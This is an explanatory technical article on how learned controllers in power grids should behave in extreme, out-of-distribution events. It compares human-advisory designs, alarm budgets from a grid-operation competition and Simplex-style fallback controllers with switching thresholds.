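# How AI Controllers in Critical Infrastructure Should Behave in Extreme Events Outside Their Training

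## What learned controllers do in infrastructure, and what takes them outside their training

Power grids, telecom networks and logistics systems have relied on automatic control for decades. Most of that automation follows rules written by engineers, such as switching in a piece of equipment when the voltage at a substation falls below a set value. A growing share now uses models trained on past measurements or many hours of simulated operation. Training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the forecasts or actions that would have worked well. A learned controller is software whose control decisions come at least partly from such a model.

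The approach works as long as new conditions resemble the training data. Some of the days when infrastructure matters most bring conditions that do not, such as a record heatwave, a geomagnetic storm, or a blackout like the one that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Engineers call these conditions out of distribution. Utilities are already using the software, but engineers have not agreed on what it should do in such conditions.

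### Forecasting, advising and acting

How much damage a model can do outside its training depends on where its output goes. A forecasting model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's demand, and people or other software decide how to act on it. An advisory model proposes an action, which a person accepts or rejects. A controller operates the equipment directly.

Utilities have long used forecasts. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), reports that machine-learning models now often forecast better than the older statistical methods. A forecast has no formal authority, but it can have a lot in practice because the software downstream may take it as given. The planner in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026)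 picks a day's worth of switching actions for the Dutch high-voltage grid. It treats the forecasts of generation and demand as fixed numbers, although the paper notes that they are really random. If the forecast is badly wrong, the planner will still return a plan that is optimal for the forecast conditions rather than the actual ones.

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, also has an advisory tool, GridOptions, in its control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes how it recommends switching actions to relieve overloaded lines, a day ahead or within the day. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observation of TenneT's operators, describes one-way communication in which the tool recommends and the operator decides. GridOptions combines dynamic programming (a standard optimisation method) with hand-written heuristics, though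 people in the industry call it AI. Training data affects it only through any learned forecasts it uses as input. Advisory tools elsewhere are language models. In Pinghu, in eastern China, an assistant called Qihang helps the dispatchers of the local distribution grid, one of whom told China Daily (2025) that it had cut the time they spend retrieving information by 30 percent.

The telecom example also comes from a power company, since large utilities run their own communications networks. Southern California Edison gave the engineers in its network operations centre a chatbot, Project Orca, which uses the company's telecom manuals and data to answer questions about devices and help with fault tickets. The engineers do the repairs themselves, but Stewart and colleagues still want strict validation of the chatbot's answers, because an engineer who follows a wrong instruction does the same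 harm as a machine that carries one out.

The clearest case of a power system that lets a model set equipment values from live data is in Japan. The grid in the Nagano region carries power over long distances from large plants, and solar panels have made its voltage harder to hold steady. Chubu Electric Power Grid used to calculate voltage setpoints for its generators in advance, for the most severe conditions it considered. That left most of the daily adjustment to other devices, which wore out faster. Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026) describe the replacement in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*. They used one year of grid data to calculate the best settings for the generators, transformers and compensation devices, then trained models to reproduce those settings. The models have recommended settings from live data since 16 May 2023. The company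 calls this "on-line control" but also credits its operators with achieving good voltage "with the assistance of AI", so the system is somewhere between an adviser and a controller.

The Nagano case shows a common tradeoff with learned controllers. Engineers had chosen the old setpoints for the worst days, which made them wasteful on ordinary ones. A model that reproduces the best settings for an ordinary year may lose some of the safety margin those setpoints provided.

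Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana as a successful example of closed-loop operation, in which the software's output goes straight back into the grid. The company's system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. This account does not distinguish between predicting failures and acting on them, and the system may well use machine learning only for the predictions.

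Logistics companies give models direct authority more readily, at least indoors. Amazon announced in July 2025 that a model called DeepFleet would coordinate the movements of its roughly one million warehouse robots, and nobody approves each route. But a bad route wastes only a few seconds, and a warehouse robot can simply stop in most emergencies. A power grid cannot, because its supply and demand have to match at every moment. For a grid controller, doing nothing is also a control action and can sometimes do serious harm.

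As of 2026, models are widely used for forecasting in the power sector, advise in a growing number of control rooms, and act on their own in few places that matter for the whole grid. Stewart and colleagues write that fully autonomous optimisation is "still approached cautiously". NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the USA with partly developed tools for choosing network layouts, mostly for planning within a day or between days. It estimated that full automation would need a further £50–100 million of investment. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use.

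These counts are rough, and regulators do not have better ones. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. One of its reasons, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, was "functional brittleness", in which software works until conditions change.

### N-1 and the clock

Two features of grid operation shape everything a controller may do. One is a safety margin called N-1.

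Every power line has a thermal limit, the flow above which it overheats. Operators track the ratio of flow to limit, often written ρ, and a line with ρ near 1 can carry little more. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) uses this ratio to describe Learning to Run a Power Network, a well-known family of simulated benchmarks on which learned controllers have done well. But keeping ρ below 1 on every line is not enough, because the N-1 rule also requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single line, transformer or generator.

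A town might draw 120 megawatts (MW) over two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. Each line carries 60 MW, so ρ is 0.6 and nothing looks wrong. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW, ρ jumps to 1.2, and its protection may soon disconnect it too. This setup breaks the N-1 rule even before a line fails. The rule limits the town to 100 MW, half of the lines' combined capacity.

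For a real grid, software repeats this calculation for each possible failure and takes the worst result. Groeneveld and colleagues write it as

LF₁(g, t) = max over b of u_b(g, t)

where g is the network layout, t the hour, and u_b the loading of line or transformer b after the single failure that is worst for it. They are careful about what a value under 100 percent means. It rules out thermal overloads in a simplified power-flow model, for the failures on the list, and does not certify voltage, dynamic stability or the behaviour of protection equipment. N-1 also makes no promise about a storm that takes out four lines in ten minutes. A grid that meets the rule perfectly can still be well outside what its operators planned for.

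The other feature is time. Different layers of control respond to a disturbance at very different speeds.

| Time after the disturbance | What responds | In the example town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milliseconds | Protection relays | A tree touches a line, and relays open the breakers at both ends |
| Seconds | Automatic control | Generators raise output as frequency falls; regulators correct the voltage |
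| Minutes | Operators | Staff call up more generation, switch substations or cut off some customers |
| Hours | Restoration | Crews and operators restart plants and reconnect districts one at a time |

Relays have the shortest deadline and mostly follow fixed rules, but they depend on other infrastructure. The main relays on a transmission line exchange sampled measurements over a communication link, with back-up relays behind them (Otani, 2024, *Optimizing Power Supply Stability through ICT Utilization in Power Systems*). Stewart and colleagues use autonomous protection as an example when they argue that high-consequence actions may need fallback and manual conditions.

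The slow end of the table reflects the time people need for careful work. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that German operators typically need about 45 minutes to work out a change of network layout by hand, and that Belgian operators aim for under 30. Those figures are for planning, and in an emergency people act faster, with fewer studies to support their decisions. The last row includes black start, which means restarting a dead grid from power plants that need no outside supply.

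### Four ways to leave the training data

"Out of distribution" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The same town can illustrate them.

The simplest way for a controller to be taken outside its training is to receive an input beyond the range of its training data. Suppose a town's electricity demand forecast is trained on ten summers in which the temperature never passed 36 °C, and tomorrow will reach 41 °C. The forecast will depend on the type of model. Gradient-boosted trees, a common choice for this job, sort each new case into groups of past cases and add up values fitted to those groups. They group the 41 °C day with the hottest days in the training data and forecast roughly the demand of a 36 °C day, which is too low if people keep switching on air conditioners. A neural network may instead extend the upward trend and forecast too much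 demand, because demand rises little once every air conditioner in town is running at full power.

A change in the physics or the network layout is harder to spot because every input can look normal. Suppose a storm brings down both lines and the town runs as an island, a part of the grid operating separately from the rest, with one gas plant and a battery. Demand is 60 MW and the weather is mild. While the town was connected, a factory starting up and drawing 5 MW did not visibly change the frequency. On the island, those 5 MW are about 8 percent of demand, and the frequency drops sharply. A battery controller trained only on the connected grid has learned a relation between its actions and their effects that is wrong for the island. Geomagnetically induced currents, which are slowly varying currents that changes in the Earth's magnetic field drive through long conductors, can alter the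 physics in a similar way by disrupting transformers. Chubu's year of data has a milder form of the same problem because it can contain only the layouts that occurred in that year.

Measurements can also go missing or be wrong. If a communication link fails, a voltage reading may freeze at its last good value. If the true voltage then falls to 90 percent of normal while the reading stays at 100 percent, the controller does nothing. A frozen reading is worse than a missing one, because software can check for missing values. Training in simulation tends to omit such faults. Sandia, a US national laboratory, tested an AI voltage controller on real hardware before any field deployment, partly to see whether it still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed. One of its researchers said that simulations capture the dynamics of a grid but not really the communication problems.

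Finally, the goal can change while the data stays the same, which also leaves the operator with a model trained for the wrong task. On an ordinary day operators want low cost and little wear. The Dutch planner, for example, minimises the number of switching actions and the hours spent away from the standard layout, as well as the worst N-1 loading. In an emergency, wear on a breaker hardly matters. Suppose the town's island has 50 MW of generation for 60 MW of demand. The right move is to cut off 10 MW of customers at once to save the rest. A controller may keep everyone connected until the whole island collapses if its training heavily penalised every lost megawatt and included no case where shedding load was the best choice. An engineer can rewrite the Dutch planner's objective, but most learned controllers would have to be retrained, because the objective shaped the model during training.

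A large blackout can bring all four together: extreme readings, a grid in pieces, dead sensors, and survival as the only goal.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

It would help if a model's stated margin of error grew in such conditions. Whether it does depends on which uncertainty the margin measures.

Some of it is ordinary randomness. Two January evenings with identical weather will differ in demand because people do slightly different things, and no amount of extra data removes that. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from a lack of relevant data, and it would shrink if more arrived. If θ ranges over all the models that fit the past data reasonably well, the variance of a forecast quantity y splits into the two parts:

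Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The first term is the random scatter each model predicts, averaged over the models. The second is how far apart the models' central forecasts are.

Suppose five demand models fit the town's history equally well. For a normal evening, they forecast between 79 and 81 MW, each with a margin of 3 MW, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from random variation in demand. For the 41 °C day, they forecast anything from 88 to 112 MW, yet each may still report a margin of 3 MW because it learned that margin from ordinary days. An operator with only one of the models might read "94, plus or minus 3" and conclude that the town will stay under its N-1 limit of 100 MW. The spread across all five forecasts would have shown that demand was too uncertain to support that conclusion.

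### Three answers

Engineers have three main approaches to handling conditions outside a learned controller's training. The first leaves decisions to people, either by having the model only ever advise or by transferring control from the automated system to an operator, which is called a handback. The second switches to a fallback controller, which is simpler and well understood, when the learned one is not trusted. The third keeps the learned controller working in a reduced mode, often behind a safety filter that tests each proposed action against known limits and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. This third approach aims for graceful degradation, in which the system loses performance in planned steps and keeps its essential functions.

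Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how badly learned forecasts fail in record conditions. An adviser that relies on a bad forecast will mislead its operators when they most need it. Handback and fallback both need a trigger, which depends on whether the model, or a monitor beside it, can detect that conditions have left the training data. Handback also depends on whether people can take over in the time the grid allows, and a fallback is of little use if the same event has cut its power or data link. After a blackout, somebody has to decide when the learned controller can return to a grid that may still be split into islands. For all three designs, it is unclear how to test behaviour in events that have hardly ever happened.

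## The case for leaving decisions to people, with the model as adviser

Most grid operators that use learned models still leave the decisions to people. Many operators and several governments want to keep it that way, and they worry most about extreme events.

### Why a person should decide

One reason to leave decisions to people is that they can get information the model has no input for. In the case of the frozen voltage reading, a learned controller does nothing while the true voltage falls. An operator looking at the same screen might also do nothing for a few minutes, but then a factory may call to complain that its motors are tripping, and a technician at the substation may read a different number off the meter.

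Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) make the general version of this argument in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*. They would give AI the tasks that need speed and precision and leave people the decisions that need judgment, because people understand context and adapt to new situations. Their co-authors include staff of the French and Dutch grid operators, two railways and Portugal's air traffic service. The article is a position paper and does not measure how well operators adapt.

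Using the model as an adviser also avoids having to transfer control in an emergency. An AI controller that has been running the grid would have to hand it over to a person who may have had little to do for months. An operator who has been making the decisions all along can continue without the model's advice if it fails.

This second argument is only as strong as the operator's ability to decide without the tool. An operator who has accepted the top recommendation every day for two years is formally in charge, but may be out of practice at finding a solution alone.

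### What the security agencies ask for

The most detailed official version of this view is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA wrote it with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps or substations.

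The agencies ask owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". They give safety and delay as reasons, and warn elsewhere that problems with a model in direct control "can escalate before operators become aware of them". If a model changes control logic by itself, they want built-in points where a person steps in, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold. Their strongest warning is about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

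Owners are also asked to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the model's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. Every process that uses AI should have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual work. Owners should write the AI's failure states into their safety procedures and incident plans, including how staff can bypass or replace the AI.

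Suppose the example town's grid company uses a model to recommend voltage settings. Following this guidance, the company might decide to stop using the model and return to the old precalculated settings if three recommendations in one day fall outside an agreed range. Its incident plan would name the person who switches the model off and explain how to do it if the control network is down. The company would settle all this beforehand, so that nobody has to argue during a storm about whether to keep trusting the model.

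CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. This physically limits the model to advising, since it cannot open a breaker even if it is wrong. The agencies also tell owners to ask vendors whether a product works without the vendor's cloud, and to make sure operators can disable AI features. To counter the loss of skill, they want staff trained to check the AI's output against other sources, including voltage readings and their own senses.

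Delay is an odd reason for adding a person, because a model may be too slow for some control tasks but a person is even slower. The request makes more sense if conventional automation, which the agencies accept as a fallback, continues to handle tasks with deadlines of seconds. On that reading, the guidance leaves decisions to people only when they have time to make them and relies on simple controllers for the rest.

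### Where the grid operators stand

RTE (2025), the French transmission operator, describes a similar division of work in its research plan for 2025 to 2028. It wants AI to focus operators' attention and reduce their workload, partly through complex alarms with explanations. Other tools would propose preventive actions. TenneT's GridOptions, which suggests switching plans to Dutch operators, works in a mode that *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls "AI-assisted full human control".

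Newer tools also leave decisions to people. VDE (2026), the German electrical engineering association, describes GridCompanion, an assistant from the Fraunhofer research institute that helps control-room staff with analysis and does not intervene in the grid. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes language-model agents that run simulations for grid engineers. Its requirements include human oversight, which it links to the EU's AI Act, even though the agents only carry out studies.

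Operators want the advice because the job is getting harder. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a paper from RTE, argued that control-room staff had to handle more information, more uncertainty and more separate applications, and that the existing style of supervision could not keep up. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine-learning support as a way for operators to make faster and better-informed decisions "during critical moments".

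The advisory position is weakest in critical moments, which are also the most likely to fall outside the model's training. An operator can then protect the grid only if they can tell good advice from bad. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an operator who trusts the AI too much in an emergency and skips a manual step on a congested line, which could start a cascade of failures. CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can also weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations.

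An adviser could help by warning the operator when its advice is doubtful. RTE and its research partners based a competition on this idea.

### A budget for the operator's attention

An adviser can attach a confidence level to every suggestion for the operator to monitor, or it can raise an alarm only when its confidence is low. Marot, Donnot and colleagues chose alarms in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) because they doubted that people are physically able to stay vigilant all the time.

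About 100 participants entered the competition in the summer and autumn of 2021. Each submitted an agent, a program that ran a simulated grid for a week at a time in five-minute steps. The agent could switch lines, rearrange substations and change the output of power plants, with more than 70,000 discrete actions to choose from. A simulated opponent cut one line at a time, about once a day, for two to eight hours. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. If any customers lost supply, the run ended in failure.

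The agent could also send the operator an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. An agent that sends alarms constantly would catch every failure and be useless, so the organisers gave the imaginary operator a limited attention budget, α. The budget can never exceed 3. At each step it changes as follows:

α falls by 1 if the agent sends an alarm

α rises by 1.5/288 if it does not

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, and the amount used by one alarm takes 16 hours to recover. An agent whose budget is below 1 cannot send an alarm.

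The organisers set the ideal alarm time at 35 minutes before the failure, to give a person time for a proper study. That is demanding, because German operators need about 45 minutes to plan a new layout by hand. An alarm counts if it comes 10 to 60 minutes ahead, because a later one leaves the operator no time to study the problem and an earlier one is too vague to be useful.

An agent that gets through the week scores 100 for its alarms, however many it sent. An agent that fails without a valid alarm scores −200. For a failure with a valid alarm, the score depends on the lead time L in minutes and on a factor F, which is 1 if the alarm named the right area and about two-thirds if it did not. The formula printed in the paper is linear in the timing error, but the published scores fit a squared term:

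S = 100 × (1 − ((35 − L)/25)²) × F

One of the agents warned 20 minutes before a failure but named the wrong area. Its timing was off by 15 minutes. Dividing that by 25 and squaring the result gives 0.36, so the timing earns 64 points. Naming the wrong area reduces this by a third, to the published score of 42.7. The linear formula would have given 26.7, since the squared one penalizes small timing errors less.

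The alarm score made up 30 percent of the final result. The other 70 percent measured how cheaply the agent ran the grid.

### What the warnings were worth

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each survived 16 of the 24 test weeks. Xd_silly gave a valid warning in 5 of its 8 failures and SupremaciaChina in 4 of 8, a difference too small to rank them by. This table gives each agent's best alarm in every week that at least one of them failed, with lead times converted to minutes.

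| Test week | Xd_silly: lead time, score | SupremaciaChina: lead time, score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December, first | 10 min, −200 | 10 min, −200 |
| December, second | 45 min, 56 | 40 min, 64 |
| February | 10 min, −200 | 15 min, 24 |
| January, first | 20 min, 42.7 | 75 min, −200 |
| January, second | 35 min, 66.7 | 45 min, 56 |
| June | 35 min, 100 | survived |
| March | survived | 10 min, −200 |
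| November, first | 40 min, 64 | 10 min, −200 |
| November, second | 10 min, −200 | 20 min, 42.7 |

In all seven failures that drew the penalty, the agent had sent an alarm. Six of the alarms came 10 minutes before the collapse, which counted as too late. Marot and colleagues report that such failures often came right after the opponent cut a high-voltage line. The 15-minute limit on overloads probably explains the timing, because an agent that reacts only after an overload appears has two or three steps left.

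The agents were also poor at locating the trouble. The scores imply that only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, while guessing among three areas would have got about three right. Nine is a small sample, but an operator who started a study in the area the alarm named would usually have started in the wrong place.

The first January week shows why agents needed to save their alarm budget. SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before it failed and had no budget left for another. It then took a long series of switching actions, apparently without a plan, that moved the grid far from its normal layout. Xd_silly got through the same period with four actions and nearly finished the week. When it failed, it had saved enough budget for the alarm that scored 42.7.

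The difference came partly from how the agents decided when to call for help. SupremaciaChina used rules that reacted to overloads and disconnected lines, and a model trained to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate. Xd_silly used a neural network to search for sequences of up to four actions, then simulated the most promising ones and sent an alarm only if none of them would relieve the overload. As a result, it had too little budget to send an alarm 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for SupremaciaChina.

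Even so, Xd_silly sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the roughly 130 simulated days it kept the grid running. Five failures had a usable warning. After most of the other alarms, the agent coped by itself. An operator might reasonably start to ignore the alarms, and the competition's budget does not model that. CISA and its partners also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They advise owners to compare a system's false positives with how often the real problem occurs.

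### Why a better agent gives less warning

Marot and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could send the alarms. If one line was out of service and another was overloaded, the rule sent an alarm for the overloaded area. They attached it to two agents and ran each through 24 month-long scenarios, all of which ended in failure.

One agent did nothing, and the rule gave a valid warning in 14 of its 24 failures. The other was an expert system that used heavy simulation to choose corrective actions, and the rule gave a valid warning in only 10 of its failures.

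They then improved the rule by adding a form of the N-1 test. At each step, it simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack. If the worst predicted loading was above a threshold and there had been no recent alarm, it warned the operator before anything had gone wrong. The new rule caught 21 failures of the passive agent but only 13 of the capable one.

With the passive agent, an overload after a line failure leads almost directly to collapse, because the agent does nothing about it. A capable agent clears most of its overloads, so an overload is usually a false warning of collapse.

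False alarms also use up the budget. Suppose a capable agent meets five overloads in one day, three hours apart, clears the first four and fails on the fifth. The rule sends an alarm for each of the first three. The budget starts at 3 and recovers by about 0.19 between overloads, so it is at 0.375 after the third alarm. By the fifth overload it has recovered only to 0.75, which is too little for another alarm, so the rule gives no warning of the day's only failure. With the passive agent, the first overload would have been fatal, so the first alarm would have been correct.

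The failures that remain are also harder ones, because a capable agent has already dealt with every problem it could foresee and solve. They tend to be sudden, such as the loss of a critical line, or to come from several actions that each looked sensible. If the alarm uses the same simulation as the agent, it will miss the same problems. Improving an adviser can therefore make its failures both rarer and harder to predict, which is bad for an operator who has come to rely on it.

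The improved rule suggests a better kind of alarm. Once a line has failed, it is usually too late to give the operator 35 minutes' notice. But an adviser can warn in advance that it would have no solution if a particular line failed, so the operator can prepare.

The competition was easier than a real extreme event. The agents saw the complete state of the grid and could test actions in a simulator that matched it, and the opponent never cut two lines at once. A severe storm could remove all of these advantages, so the results probably overstate how well such agents would warn anyone during one.

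### From a formula to real operators

In the competition, a budget formula stood in for the human operator. Nobody received the alarms, and sending one changed nothing on the grid. The experiment therefore measured whether an alarm came in time and named the right area, but it could not measure whether a person would have believed the alarm or saved the grid after receiving it.

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has since adopted the alarm idea. Its AINETUS assistant has an alarm function, according to AI4REALNET (2026). LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, says AINETUS gives operators recommendations with explanations and uncertainty estimates. Researchers still use the competition's family of benchmarks, most recently in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026).

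Such alarms would be more useful if they gave the last time to decide, which Mussi and colleagues define as the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time the action needs. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes, the operator has 5 minutes to decide whether to raise a power plant's output, which takes 10 minutes, and 14 minutes to decide on a switching action that takes 1 minute. These times would show the operator which options were about to expire and when there was only time to approve or reject the suggestion. Whether people can take over that quickly is a separate question.

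The same paper argues that the adviser should not make every decision look easy, because simple explanations can amount to asking for blind trust. It recommends letting operators explore alternatives and see where the tool goes wrong. Koster reaches a similar conclusion about the one-way tools in TenneT's control room. Both call for two-way communication, so that an operator could tell the tool that a sensor is broken or a plant is about to close.

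There is little evidence yet on whether any of this works with real people. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, but reports no results from operators. RTE plans to have an experimental control room ready for research from 2028, with a simulated grid and a "game master" program that creates scenarios and scores how well the grid is run.

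The most informative recent case from a working control room is evidence against the advisory position. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, built a tool to recommend when to activate control energy, the reserve power that corrects differences between supply and demand (Swissgrid, 2026). Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. The company brought in interns to help run the tool and increase its use. Between January and May 2025, it converted the tool into an autopilot that chooses the cheapest suitable offers and activates them without operator approval.

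This was everyday balancing, with many small decisions and a clear measure of cost, so we can learn little from it about storms or blackouts. But an adviser that operators are too busy to consult on an ordinary day is unlikely to help them in an emergency. Swissgrid's operators now keep an overview and check the autopilot's results regularly. If the autopilot goes wrong in conditions unlike those in its data, they will have to take back control, which advisory use was supposed to avoid.

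## The case for switching to a simpler controller with known limits

Swissgrid's autopilot activates reserve power without human approval, and many faster control tasks leave no time for approval. For such tasks, some engineers accept a learned controller only if it is paired with a simpler one whose behaviour they can verify. The simpler controller takes over when the learned one is about to cause trouble. Engineers then don't have to prove that the learned controller is safe, only that the simpler one is safe and will always take over in time.

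### Using simplicity to control complexity

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it and described it in an early report, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995).

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea using sorting programs. Suppose engineers have a slow program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct. They can still use the fast one if they stop it from adding, changing or deleting items, check that its output is in order, and set a timer. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be correct even if a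 person did the sorting in its place.

Physical control is harder, because there may be no quick way to check that a command is correct. Sha proposes checking instead whether the simple controller could still stabilise the state that the command would produce. If it could, the system can carry out the command even though its quality is unknown. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the second one can handle.

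Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works despite every fault in an agreed fault model. The proof is a bit like the N-1 rule in that it does not cover faults left out of the model.

### How the switch works

A Simplex system has a learned controller, a fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between them. The decision module relies on a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. While the learned controller is in charge, each control step goes like this:

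1. The learned controller reads the measurements and proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If that state is recoverable, the action goes ahead.
4. If it is not, the fallback takes over and stays in control until a separate condition for return is met.

Recoverable is a stricter requirement than acceptable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on this family of methods, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. If the brakes can slow a car by at most a, then a car at distance d from the wall with speed v is recoverable only if

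v² ≤ 2ad

The decision module therefore needs to know how fast things are changing as well as where they stand.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. It controls a simulated microgrid, a small network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The learned controller is a neural network with 198,672 trainable parameters that regulates the voltage of the solar inverter, which converts the panels' output for the grid. The fallback is droop control, a traditional method that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power. Three equations per inverter describe its behavior.

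To find the recoverable states, they computed a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state, and that stays positive under the fallback if it starts positive. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module estimates the value ĥ that h would have one step later if the network's action went ahead. It switches if

ĥ − λ ≤ 0

where λ is the largest error the estimate could contain. It also switches if any measured quantity could leave its permitted range within the step.

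In the test of the switch, a deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage. On average, the fallback took over about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded its limit. The trained network never triggered the switch in its 300 ordinary runs. With the microgrid connected to the main grid, the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for droop control.

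The neural network ran on a computer off campus, so its commands arrived a step late. The switch and the fallback controller ran inside the grid simulator, so a slow link could not delay the takeover. This arrangement is sensible for a real substation too.

### Where to put the threshold

Nine milliseconds was enough in that microgrid because its voltage could change only by a limited amount in one time step. The same reasoning applies to margins for slower processes. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step.

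Take one of the lines into the example town, with its limit of 100 MW, so that one percentage point of loading is 1 MW. A learned controller schedules the town's battery and gas plant to keep costs low. The fallback is a fixed rule that raises the gas plant's output, and it needs 5 minutes to reverse a rise in the line's loading. According to past records, the loading never rises by more than 2 points a minute. The line can therefore gain at most 10 points before the fallback turns it around, and switching at 90 percent is early enough. In general, the threshold is

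L = 100 − rT

where r is the fastest rise in points per minute and T is the fallback's response time in minutes.

Suppose a storm front cuts the town's solar output while demand is climbing, and the loading rises by 6 points a minute. Switching at 90 percent lets the line reach 120 percent. To keep the line from exceeding 100 percent, the switch would have had to come at 70. The controller, the fallback and the decision module all worked as designed, but the switching margin was based on ordinary days.

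The response time can change as well. If the storm also slows the gas plant, the thresholds become:

| Fastest rise in loading | Fallback needs 5 minutes | Fallback needs 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points a minute | 90% | 80% |
| 6 points a minute | 70% | 40% |

Any delay in the measurements lowers the threshold further. If the decision module reads the loading only once a minute, the threshold drops from 70 percent to 64 percent.

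If the operator chose a threshold of 40 percent to be safe, the fallback would be in control nearly all the time, because each line carries 60 percent when the town draws 120 MW. The company would then get little benefit from the learned controller. Chubu's old worst-case setpoints in Nagano had the same drawback.

A better decision module would use the measured rate of change instead of the historical maximum. A line at 95 percent and rising by half a point a minute will peak at 97.5 percent five minutes later, so the learned controller can remain in charge. If the line is at 75 percent but rising by 6 points a minute, it will peak at 105 percent, so the system must switch to the simpler controller. This method recovers most of the lost performance, but it assumes that the rise will not speed up during those five minutes.

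It also works only if the loading rises gradually. When one of the town's two lines fails, the loading on the other immediately doubles, and no threshold on the present loading would give the fallback time to act. The decision module would also have to run the N-1 test, but that test covers the loss of only one line, and a storm can take out more.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the switching threshold during operation, based on how wrong recent safety predictions have been. In two simulated environments, this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in out-of-distribution conditions. The paper describes its guarantee as soft. The method widens the safety margin only after errors occur, so it should work better in a heatwave that builds up over days than in a storm that arrives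 in ten minutes. Another option is to switch when the model's own uncertainty is high, if that uncertainty rises when conditions fall outside its training.

### When the model behind the switch is wrong

The town's margin came from two numbers, but most decision modules get theirs from a mathematical model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safety guarantees are invalid if the real system differs significantly from that model.

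In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested switching to a fallback controller on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Every 0.05 seconds, a decision module predicted where the main controller's command would take the robot. If the fallback could not recover from there, the module switched to it before the command was carried out. They injected faults into the main controller and varied how many steps ahead the module looked, to measure how much this mattered.

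- In a simulation with the same equations as the safety proof, one step was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres in 4,000 runs.
- In a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, one step was far too few, but ten kept the robot within its limit.
- On the physical robot, one step let it stray by up to 11.44 metres. Ten steps failed in two of nine test set-ups. Only fifteen worked in all of them.

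The realistic simulator was much better than the equations, but the margin it gave was still too small. Jäger and colleagues could find the right margin by letting the robot leave its path a few dozen times. A grid operator cannot do that with a real storm and has to choose a margin from simulations that may also underestimate it.

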